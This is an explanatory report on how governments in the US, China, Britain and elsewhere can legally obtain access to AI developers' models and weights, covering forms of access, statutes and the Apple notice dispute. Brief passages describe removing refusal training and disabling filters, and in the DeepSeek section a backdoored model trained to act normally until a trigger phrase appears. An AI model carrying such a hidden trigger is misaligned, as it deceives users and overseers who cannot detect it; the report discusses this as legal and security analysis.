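# Government legal access to AI developers' models and weights

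## What can a government ask for when it wants access to an AI model?

A government that wants access to a privately built AI model can seek information about the model, use of it, or a copy of it. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Many of them keep their models on servers they control and sell only the use of them. Governments often want more than that, both to find out whether a model is dangerous and to use it for their own work, including secret work they would not send through a company's servers.

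A government can get access to an AI model through laws that let officials order a company to help, whether or not it does business with the state, or through rules that bind a company only because it sells to the state. In either case, much depends on what "access" means, and people use the word loosely. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), that could mean using a model through a service the company runs, installing a version inside a government environment, or getting access to test the security of classified networks.

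Suppose an agency like the NSA wants to test a new model's skill at cyber-attacks and, if the model does well, run it on a classified network that has no connection to the developer. The agency's request should depend on which parts of the model each job needs.

### What a model consists of

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Anyone with a copy and suitable software and hardware can run the model and alter it. A copy is not hard to carry, even for a model with trillions of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

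The finished weights can't be used without source code that loads them and turns an input into an output. Separate code trains the model. Training produces the weights from training data, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points along the way.

Other parts are involved only when people use the model. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Safety filters, often small models themselves, screen inputs and outputs. A copy of the weights does not include these filters, but it does include the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency comes from training. Using the model also produces logs of prompts and answers, and traces of what the model did when it operated other software.

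The developer does not necessarily hold everything a government might ask for. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, distinguishes the model's owner, who has the weights, checkpoints and training data, from a business that deploys someone else's model, which has the logs, the system prompts and the records of the model's actions. An outside regulator starts with only inputs and outputs. So if an agency wants to know how hackers used a model last month, it may need to ask a cloud company or a software firm, which a law that covers only developers will not reach.

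The know-how behind a model is also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it. A demand for "the model" would not cover it, but an order to answer questions might.

### Why nobody can reliably recall a copy

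A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can cut off that access at any time, and a government can force it to. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude and Mythos models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during Anthropic's dispute with the administration over export controls.

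Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run it as well as the original, without any contact with the developer. The developer can demand deletion and the holder can promise it, but an outsider cannot reliably check that no backup survives. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use, makes checking harder because it changes the weights, so a search for the original file will not find the new version. Encryption can restrict a copy to approved machines, but only until the holder can read the unencrypted weights.

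The distinction between using a model and holding a copy of it matters so much in law because a court that ends a government's right to use its copy still cannot restore the developer's exclusive possession of the model.

### Six forms of access, from shallow to deep

Researchers usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access as also having a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access as having a full view of them. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" for having the logs and system prompts with no view of the internals, and "white-box" for possessing the weights, which Charnock and colleagues do not require. A statute or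 contract that used these words without defining them would invite a dispute. Plainer terms are safer, such as "query access" for using a model through its inputs and outputs, and "internal access" for inspecting or computing with its weights and internal activity.

**Documents.** The shallowest request is for documents. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information a developer could provide, covering the training data, how the model is configured for use, the developer's own tests, and its safety measures. Each can be disclosed in more or less detail. For internal testing, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no statement of whether the company's results contradict the outsider's, while a detailed one includes full reports and transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards. With the detailed version, our agency could learn what the developer already knows about the model's hacking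 skill and plan its own tests to fill the gaps, but it could not confirm what the developer reported. Sharing documents also carries risk, since a precise description of how the filters work would help anyone trying to get past them.

**Query access** lets the agency ask the model its own questions. An ordinary account is poorly suited to this, because the agency may not be able to tell whether a model that refuses to write attack code is unable to write it or has only been trained not to. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer can also provide a version of the model without refusal training, a view of its raw reasoning, or a way to turn off the filters.

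A joint test in July 2026 gives an idea of what the agency would measure. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. One task was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Another task used 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser engine. The best closed models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the figures show the most those models could do rather than what a customer would encounter.

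Disabling a closed model's safeguards requires the developer's cooperation. Such cooperation is fairly common. According to the Miami Herald, CAISI has reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet open to the public. But query access has two weaknesses even when the developer cooperates. First, testers can't try everything a user might type, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Second, the questions normally go to the developer's servers, so an agency running a classified test would have to show the developer its questions or find some arrangement that prevents this.

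A government can ask for **internal access on the developer's premises**, which lets the agency's staff work with the model's internals while the weights stay with the developer. Staff can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives a steadier estimate of ability than counting successes over repeated attempts. They can fine-tune the model on hacking material to see what a determined misuser could bring out, and they can examine its internal activity for dangerous abilities that its answers do not reveal. The developer can offer much of this access remotely over a restricted connection. For sensitive material, it can also use what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls clean rooms, which are isolated environments that lower the risk of exposure.

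Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably keep the risk acceptable, but they concede that someone with deep enough access can work out a model's size and design and, in extreme cases, recover weights. The agency has gained little independence from the company, because the developer owns the machines and can end the session.

**A copy run in a government environment.** This is the form of access the agency needs for its second wish. In August 2025, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at three nuclear-weapons laboratories. With such a copy, the agency could put secret questions to the model without sending them to the company. It could also keep using the model if the two fell into a dispute or the company went bankrupt, at least for as long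 as the software and any licence checks allowed.

Anthropic argued in a court filing that it loses all control of a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) summarises the company's position that it can neither see the deployed model nor shut it down. Anthropic had every reason to argue this, as the Pentagon had branded it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over its terms of use, but the claim fits how a file on a disconnected network behaves. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump nonetheless told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

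An agency that runs a copy of a model on its own machines does not necessarily have the right to open it. The copy may be sealed, or a contract may forbid tampering with it.

A government can ask for **a transferred copy that it may alter**. If the copy is unsealed and the agency is free to change it, the agency can do nearly everything the developer can. It can train the model not to refuse requests, fine-tune it on secret records of past intrusions, study its internals unobserved, and install further copies on other networks. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can take it away. That seems right for the model the agency already has, but it is less convincing over several years, since the agency would still need chips, skilled staff and, before long, a newer model trained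 by someone else.

Grogan mainly has in mind open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The agency needs no legal power to obtain those, so the law of access matters chiefly for closed models. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, is building systems that can switch between models from any source. Its chief AI officer told Axios that these could include an open-source model made in China (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

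**An order to change the model.** Finally, the agency might want the developer to do work, such as switching off a filter, rewriting the system prompt, or training a version that no longer refuses to attack a network. The first two are changes of settings, while the third produces new weights and may take engineers and computing time that the company had meant for something else. OpenAI chose to fine-tune a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for defensive security work. An order would oblige a company to make a model it did not choose to make, perhaps one it thinks dangerous. This form comes last because of the burden it puts on the company. It doesn't by itself make the agency independent, since the agency still relies on the developer to run the changed model if it stays on the developer's servers.

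### The two legal routes

A **compelled-cooperation statute** is a law that lets the state order a company to assist it, supply it or disclose information, even if the company has not chosen to deal with the state. Where the statute allows it, an official or a judge can order a developer that has never sold anything to the government to give an agency's testers access to its model, or to deliver a version for a classified network.

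A **procurement-linked disclosure rule** requires a company to disclose information or grant access because it sells to the government, directly or through others. The agency writes its demands into the terms of the purchase, and can make testing a condition of the contract. The developer can refuse access, but it then loses the sale. A developer that sells through a reseller or a larger contractor may be bound by terms that the other company accepted.

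Voluntary testing belongs to neither route. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the section on this framework to create a compulsory licensing scheme. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August. This may be enough for the agency's first wish, but it does little for the second, since a month of testing gives the agency no right to run the model afterwards.

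A binding order does not necessarily give the government access to a model. The export directive to Anthropic was binding independently of any contract, but it only restricted whom the company could supply.

The distinction between the two routes can also be less clear in practice. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer that earns little from the state can disregard that risk, but one that depends on government work, or on contractors who depend on it, may be much less free to refuse than its formal rights suggest.

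### Eight questions to ask of each law

The same eight features determine what any of these laws would mean for the agency and the developer. The US voluntary framework doesn't compel anyone to hand over a model, but it shows why each feature needs to be considered separately.

1. Who is covered? A law may reach the developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, a reseller, or a foreign firm with local customers.
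2. What triggers the power? It could be a criminal investigation, an emergency, a signature on a contract, or a level of ability. Under the executive order the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark.
3. What does it reach? This means which of the six forms of access. A power over "documents" may stop short of weights, while a duty of "assistance" may stretch as far as a changed model.
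4. Can the company refuse? Breaking Defense (2026) observed that developers can decline to give access under the framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment.
5. Who reviews the decision? Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The order itself creates no right that a company could enforce in court, which is standard wording in such orders and leaves open whatever other laws allow.
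6. Is it secret? A company may or may not be free to tell its customers, the public or another government. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate".
7. What is the penalty? Fines and prison are possible under some statutes, whereas under a contract the usual threat is the loss of business.
8. Who pays? Testing uses staff and computing time, and a transferred copy may cost the developer future sales. The executive order makes no provision for paying developers for either.

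## What can Chinese law require of an AI developer?

Chinese law requires companies to help the police and the intelligence services, in wording broad enough to cover a demand for a model's weights. None of the main statutes mentions weights, so a developer that received such a demand would have to apply general terms such as "support", "data" and "materials" to something the drafters probably did not have in mind.

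Suppose officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, ask a developer in Shanghai for a copy of an unreleased model. They might want it as evidence, for example because they suspect that a foreign spy has tampered with the model, or they might want to use the model in their own work. The legal basis for the demand differs somewhat between the two cases.

### Which laws could reach the weights?

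If the officers want evidence, the Data Security Law is the most suitable law for them to use. Article 35, in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security authorities obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The authorities must first go through "strict approval procedures", which the law leaves to other state rules to detail. Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". A developer would probably lose if it argued that weights are a working part of a product rather than a record of information, because this definition is so broad.

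The officers could also use the Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in 2023. Article 41 of China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to give "necessary support and assistance" to espionage investigations. Other articles let officers enter premises and, with approval, consult and take documents, data and materials. In China Daily's text, the law's definition of espionage covers stealing state secrets and data related to national security. Article 70 extends the relevant powers to other acts that endanger national security, so the officers may not need to suspect espionage, though they do need something to investigate.

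Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. (Older commentary calls this article 28, its number before the amendments that took effect in January 2026.) A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides a service over one, which includes a chatbot company and the cloud firm that hosts it. "Technical support" could plausibly mean running the model for the officers or switching off a filter. It is much less clear whether it could mean spending weeks training a new version.

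The 2026 amendments did not add a power to demand models. Their new article on AI provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, along with stronger risk monitoring and security supervision. The amendments also raised fines and extended the law's effect abroad (Library of Congress, 2026). This extension applies to people outside China who endanger its cybersecurity, and it lets the authorities freeze their assets. It doesn't oblige an American developer with no Chinese operations to assist anyone.

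If the officers simply want to use the model, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives them the strongest argument, because it does not require a crime or an investigation. The legislature made small amendments to it in 2018. Five of its articles matter here:

- Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it.
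- Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14 lets the agencies require organisations and citizens to provide "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.
- Article 16 lets officers with the right credentials enter restricted places, ask questions, and examine or take relevant files, materials and articles.
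- Article 17 lets them use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, provided that they return them afterwards and pay.

The agencies are the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. Article 16 looks like the obvious basis for taking a copy of a model, though officers would do better to rely on the word "materials" than on "files", because the Chinese word translated as "files" means archived records rather than computer files. They could also use the article's power to ask questions to obtain the engineers' know-how. Article 17 might let them temporarily use a data centre, as a site or a building. That reading would be a stretch, but it could matter because an agency with a copy of a very large model may lack the computing power to run it.

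The distinction between seeking a model as evidence and seeking it as a tool may not limit agencies in practice. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a Swedish briefing on the intelligence law, points out that China's security statutes define national security broadly. An agency that considers a better hacking model a matter of national security could try to request it under the data or cybersecurity law as well.

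### What do AI regulators get to see?

China's AI regulators have narrower powers and use them routinely. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research, or business tools that the public cannot use. They therefore do not apply to our unreleased model until the developer prepares to launch it.

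Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a service once it is public. The provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and its "algorithm mechanism", and must give "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance" (in the translation from CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law). Most of that is access to documents. The last phrase is broad enough that an inspector could ask for a test account, and perhaps for deeper access. But it appears in a sentence about supervising a service, so an inspector who used it to take the weights for another agency would be going well beyond that purpose.

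Under article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, the internet regulator and other departments may use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only for cybersecurity. This limit may not cover everything they learn from inspecting an AI service, and it would not stop state security officers from making their own demand to the company.

Before launch, developers may also have to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment. An early draft of the measures required this of every provider of a public service. According to Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires it only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which must also file details of their algorithms. This narrowing seems to have made little difference, since ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis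 of the filing system, finds that officials generally apply that phrase to all public-facing generative AI, including models that customers reach through a programming interface.

There are two filings, the original algorithm registration and a newer registration for large models. ChinaTalk describes the first as relatively easy and largely a formality. The second is much harder and gives officials query access to the model, which they test directly over several rounds until they are satisfied.

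A national standard, which CSET has also translated, supports the filing and testing. Its annex lists 31 security risks, and ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains how the standard ties them to requirements on training data, user input and model output. The standard is only "recommended", so departing from it does not break the law, but a company waiting for permission to launch would be unwise to ignore it.

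The ordinary regulatory system gives the Chinese state a good deal of information about public models and lets it query them before most users can. The published rules do not require developers to deposit their weights.

### What would refusal cost?

The fines are small for a leading AI company. Under article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities first order a company that has not provided technical support to correct this. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $74,000 at most) and fine the responsible staff RMB 10,000 to 100,000. (CSET's English translation omits this article, but the Japanese translation from JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, includes it.) The Data Security Law sets the same amounts for refusing to hand over data, and the Counter-Espionage Law refers data refusals to those penalties.

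Penalties for individuals are harsher. Under article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime. The Counter-Espionage Law allows up to ten days' detention for intentionally obstructing officers. An executive deciding how to respond to officers would presumably consider these penalties before the fine.

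A company that resists still needs the CAC's approval for its next public model, and that approval is worth far more than RMB 500,000. No published rule makes approval depend on helping the intelligence services, but a company could reasonably fear that it does.

Under the Counter-Espionage Law, someone who disagrees with a penalty or compulsory measure has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, and can go to court within 15 days of receiving the result. The National Intelligence Law lets people report abuses and requires the authorities to investigate, but it provides no way to go to court or to suspend a demand while a complaint is pending. This is a serious gap for model weights, because officers will have had a copy for months by the time a complaint succeeds.

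Secrecy makes it harder for the developer to get outside help. Article 7 requires the developer to keep intelligence secrets, and article 29 allows up to 15 days' detention for leaking them, so the developer might be unable to warn its customers. Officials also have a duty of confidentiality, which covers trade secrets.

The intelligence and counter-espionage laws provide compensation for property losses that people suffer by assisting the authorities, but they do not settle whether a developer suffers such a loss when officers copy its weights. The developer still has its own copy but is no longer the only holder.

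Chinese law can punish a company more heavily for obeying a foreign authority than for refusing a Chinese one. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If the consequences are serious, the company can be fined RMB 1 million to RMB 5 million and lose its licence. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since issued new decrees against what it regards as foreign overreach. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* warns that conduct required by foreign law may in some circumstances create risks under Chinese law.

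### Is article 7 a duty to obey?

Much of the Western argument about Chinese technology companies concerns one sentence in article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. Some think it obliges every Chinese company to do whatever the intelligence services ask, while others think it is a statement of principle with real limits. Which reading is correct matters outside China too, partly because some American rules require suppliers to disclose such obligations.

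Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security law, made the case for the broad reading soon after the law passed, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He argued that it moved China's security legislation from defence to offence, because it created positive duties to help gather intelligence, while the earlier counter-espionage law had mainly required people to prevent spying. The law does not define "intelligence work". It does not authorise anyone to refuse a request, and it punishes "obstruction" without distinguishing it from a failure to help. The final text dropped the word "enterprises", which a May 2017 draft had included in its list of those who must assist, but Tanner doubted that this concession would give companies much relief, since officials could approach their staff as individual citizens.

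Government analysts have read the law in much the same way. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, finds that the law requires citizens to cooperate with agencies whose role includes supporting Party rule. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist in intelligence efforts.

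On the narrower reading, which starts from the words "in accordance with the law", article 7 does not itself require anyone to do anything. An agency has to make a request under some other provision, the help has to be "necessary", and article 8 protects the company's legitimate interests. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, made similar arguments when the United States was trying to keep it out of phone networks. It commissioned a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the American telecoms regulator. In 2019 the Financial Times quoted a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, who accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad.

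American scholars of Chinese law disagreed about the opinion. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania gave a statement that largely supported Huawei's position, while Donald Clarke of George Washington University wrote a detailed rebuttal, *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019). *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech-based project that studies China, questioned whether the advice was independent, because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. It added that Huawei had promoted a review by the British firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review contained a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

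Jeremy Daum, who edits the website China Law Translate, has argued that people overread the intelligence law and that its wording matters less than they suppose. If the Party can put pressure on a company through its licences, its funding or its executives' careers, a narrow reading of article 7 protects the company very little, and repealing the article would not make the company independent.

The narrow reading seems right that article 7 doesn't put a Chinese company under a standing order to send its models to the state, and that someone has to ask for them first. But the limits in the text depend on someone being able to enforce them, and, as Tanner points out, the law has no procedure for refusing. For our developer in Shanghai, the practical question is whether it could refuse and stay in business, which a better translation of article 7 will not answer.

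### What is known about DeepSeek?

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer of the R1 model, had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official also said that the company shared user information with Beijing's surveillance network, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters could not verify the procurement records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

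These are serious claims, but they come from an unnamed official, without the underlying evidence. Even if true, they do not show compulsion, since the official said DeepSeek gave its support "willingly". The procurement records also do not show much by themselves, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a military laboratory can use its models without the company's help or knowledge. The official did say that DeepSeek's support went beyond publishing its weights.

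There is better evidence about where user data went. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped. That month, a US House committee reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator. The laws described above cover data that reaches a company in China, which is a good reason not to enter secrets into the service, but this does not prove that an official has read any user data.

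China's foreign ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not rule out demands under article 35 of the Data Security Law, because they would be legal.

### What can compulsion add when the weights are public?

Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so ordering one of them to hand over a model such as Kimi K3 would be pointless. The authorities might still want several other things from the company.

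A government agency might want an unreleased model. A developer normally has a finished model for some time before publishing it, and may never publish its best one. An agency that got a copy early could look for vulnerabilities in other countries' software before the defenders had the same model. It could also ask for a checkpoint from before the refusal training, so that it wouldn't have to remove that training from the public version.

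**User data** is not in the published files. The developer receives nothing from people who run a downloaded copy, but it receives every prompt entered in its own app, and these may include source code, business plans or medical details. The logs could be more useful for intelligence than the model, and article 35 covers them without any dispute over definitions.

Officers could ask the company to make **undisclosed changes to a model**. The company could alter the model behind its app while leaving the public weights as they were, and users would struggle to notice. It could also put the change into the next public release. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and outsiders who hold the weights cannot reliably find that phrase. The statutes do not mention such an order, so it would have to count as "assistance", and the secrecy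 duty could then stop the company from warning anyone. Public inspection therefore does not guarantee that published weights are free from state interference, though someone who keeps using an old copy is safe from later changes.

All of this assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights. China Law & Practice (2026) reported in October that China would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including AI and chips, on national security grounds. If export controls covered the release of weights, more Chinese models would stay on their developers' servers, and an order to hand over a copy would again give the state something its rivals could not download.

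## Can surveillance laws written for telecoms companies reach an AI developer?

Britain, Australia and the United States all have laws that let officials order communications companies to help with surveillance. Officials can almost certainly use these laws to obtain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. It is much less certain that they could obtain a copy of a model's weights, because the laws' drafters had messages and phone calls in mind. No court in the three countries is known to have decided the point, so any answer about weights is an inference from the wording of the statutes.

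A hypothetical American developer can serve as a test case for all three countries' laws. The company has a chatbot with millions of users in each country and a more capable, unreleased model. It keeps the weights of both models on servers in the United States and has small offices in London and Sydney. Officials might want a user's prompts and the chatbot's answers, technical help such as switching off a safety filter, or the unreleased weights.

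### Is a chatbot company a telecoms operator in Britain?

Britain's main surveillance statute is the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which Parliament amended in 2024. Most of the relevant duties fall on a "telecommunications operator", which the Act defines in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*. The term includes anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK. A service qualifies if it gives people access to a system for transmitting communications, or if it helps them create, manage or store communications that may travel over such a system. Communications include data of any description, and signals "between a person and a thing".

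A chatbot seems to fit this definition. A prompt is data that a person sends to a machine over the internet, and the company usually stores the conversation. The developer would probably lose if it objected that it merely uses the internet, as a newspaper's website does, and does not provide access to it. That would be a decent argument if the definition covered only access, but it also covers creating and storing communications, and the British government has long read those words as including webmail, messaging apps and cloud storage.

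The 2024 amendments also cover a company that controls a system entirely outside the UK, if someone else uses that system to provide a service to people in the UK. This matters for a developer that has no British customers but supplies the model behind a British firm's chatbot. The definition applies to companies, not individual products, so our developer doesn't escape it by keeping its best model unreleased.

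### What could a British notice require?

A **technical capability notice** requires an operator to build or keep the ability to help the authorities. The authorities still need a warrant or another authorisation under the Act to obtain any data. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the obligations that a notice can impose. A notice can require an operator to be able to start intercepting a person's communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, and to be able to intercept up to one in 10,000 of its British users at the same time. For a chatbot with 20 million British users, that would be 2,000 people. The operator may also have to remove encryption that it applied itself, where reasonably practicable. The interception duties do not apply to a service with 10,000 users or fewer.

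Our developer could easily meet most of these demands for user data, since it normally has the prompts in readable form. A notice would matter more if the company wanted to stop keeping logs, or to process conversations so that its own staff could not read them. Section 258A, added by the 2024 amendments, allows the Home Secretary to order an operator that has previously assisted the authorities to warn her of specified changes it plans to make.

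Technical help is more limited. Under the regulations, a technical capability notice can require a company to modify, test or develop systems, so the developer's engineers might have to build a tool that copies a suspect's prompts to the police in near real time. But the work has to support warrants or authorisations under the Act. A notice would be the wrong power to use if intelligence officers wanted a safety filter switched off so that they could write attack code with the model.

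The regulations may reach the weights through hacking, which the Act calls "equipment interference". A notice can require an operator to maintain the ability to support warrants for obtaining communications, equipment data or "any other information" from equipment. Weights are information stored on equipment, so on a literal reading a warrant could cover them and a notice could require the developer to be ready to hand them over. The minister would still need to show that the warrant was necessary for a purpose such as national security, and that taking a valuable secret from a company not suspected of wrongdoing was proportionate.

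Even if a court accepted this reading, a notice based on it would be hard to enforce against our developer. British courts can enforce a technical capability notice against someone abroad only if it relates to interception or communications data (records such as who contacted whom, and when), not if it relates to equipment interference. The developer would breach a legal duty by refusing, but the Home Secretary could not get an injunction against it in Britain unless some part of the company there was subject to the same duty.

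A **national security notice** is potentially much broader. Under section 252, the Home Secretary can require an operator in the UK to take any proportionate steps she considers necessary in the interests of national security. One of the Act's examples is providing services or facilities that help an intelligence service do its work "more securely or more effectively". Running an unreleased model for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or switching off the filters on GCHQ's account would fit those words well.

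The Act bars ministers from using these notices mainly to make an operator do something that requires a warrant, so they could not use one to get people's conversations without a warrant. This limit may not protect a model's weights, because a company needs no warrant to give its own model to GCHQ. Handing over a file may not count as providing a "service" or "facility", but the Act lists these only as examples of what a notice can require.

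A developer's best protection against a national security notice is probably its corporate structure. Ministers can give a notice only to an operator in the United Kingdom. If the London office is a separate company whose staff cannot access the weights, it cannot hand them over, and the notice probably would not bind the American parent. A developer that trained its models in London, or stored a copy of the weights in a British data centre, would be in a much weaker position.

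### Can the company refuse a British notice?

The company must comply with a valid notice, but it has several chances to object. The Home Secretary must first consult it and consider the cost, technical feasibility and number of users. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review to the Home Secretary's conclusions about whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, which generally means checking whether the Home Secretary could lawfully and reasonably reach them. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) sets out the process in more detail.

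A company that receives a notice can refer it back to the Home Secretary for review. It does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review, but since the 2024 amendments it may not make changes in that period that would reduce its ability to help. The Technical Advisory Board considers the technical requirements and the cost to the company, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. If the Home Secretary then wants to confirm or vary the notice, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, must approve the decision.

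This right helps a company protect its weights because it delays the handover until after the argument. A notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements.

The company and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission. The government enforces this duty, and the duty to comply with the notice, by asking a court for an injunction. The government must contribute to the company's costs of complying, and its contribution "must never be nil", but it would not necessarily cover the commercial value a model loses when it is no longer exclusive.

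### What happened to Apple in Britain?

Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the best public evidence of how a company can resist a technical capability notice. It concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's cloud data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant.

In early 2025 the press reported that the government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read such data. Apple withdrew the feature for British users that February. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the withdrawal appears to have put Apple in compliance in effect. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says Apple withdrew the feature instead of complying. Nobody can tell which is right without seeing the notice.

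Apple also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the claim's existence secret and the hearing off the daily court list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the tribunal allowed the public to learn who the parties were and that the case was about technical capability notices. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, together with two individuals, then brought their own claim. In July 2025 the tribunal directed the government to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple, so that the tribunal could hear as much of the argument as possible in public without anyone confirming that the notice was real (Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* gives the history).

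Meanwhile the American government was pressing Britain to back down. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple said it still could not offer the feature in Britain.

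Apple began proceedings again in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice, saying that an answer would harm national security. The tribunal heard the argument in September in three parts, one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without either the groups or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In the last part, a barrister appointed by the tribunal argued in support of the excluded parties.

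On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's position and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Martin reports that the judges found Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation of the notice that they could not find elsewhere. A government spokesperson responded that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

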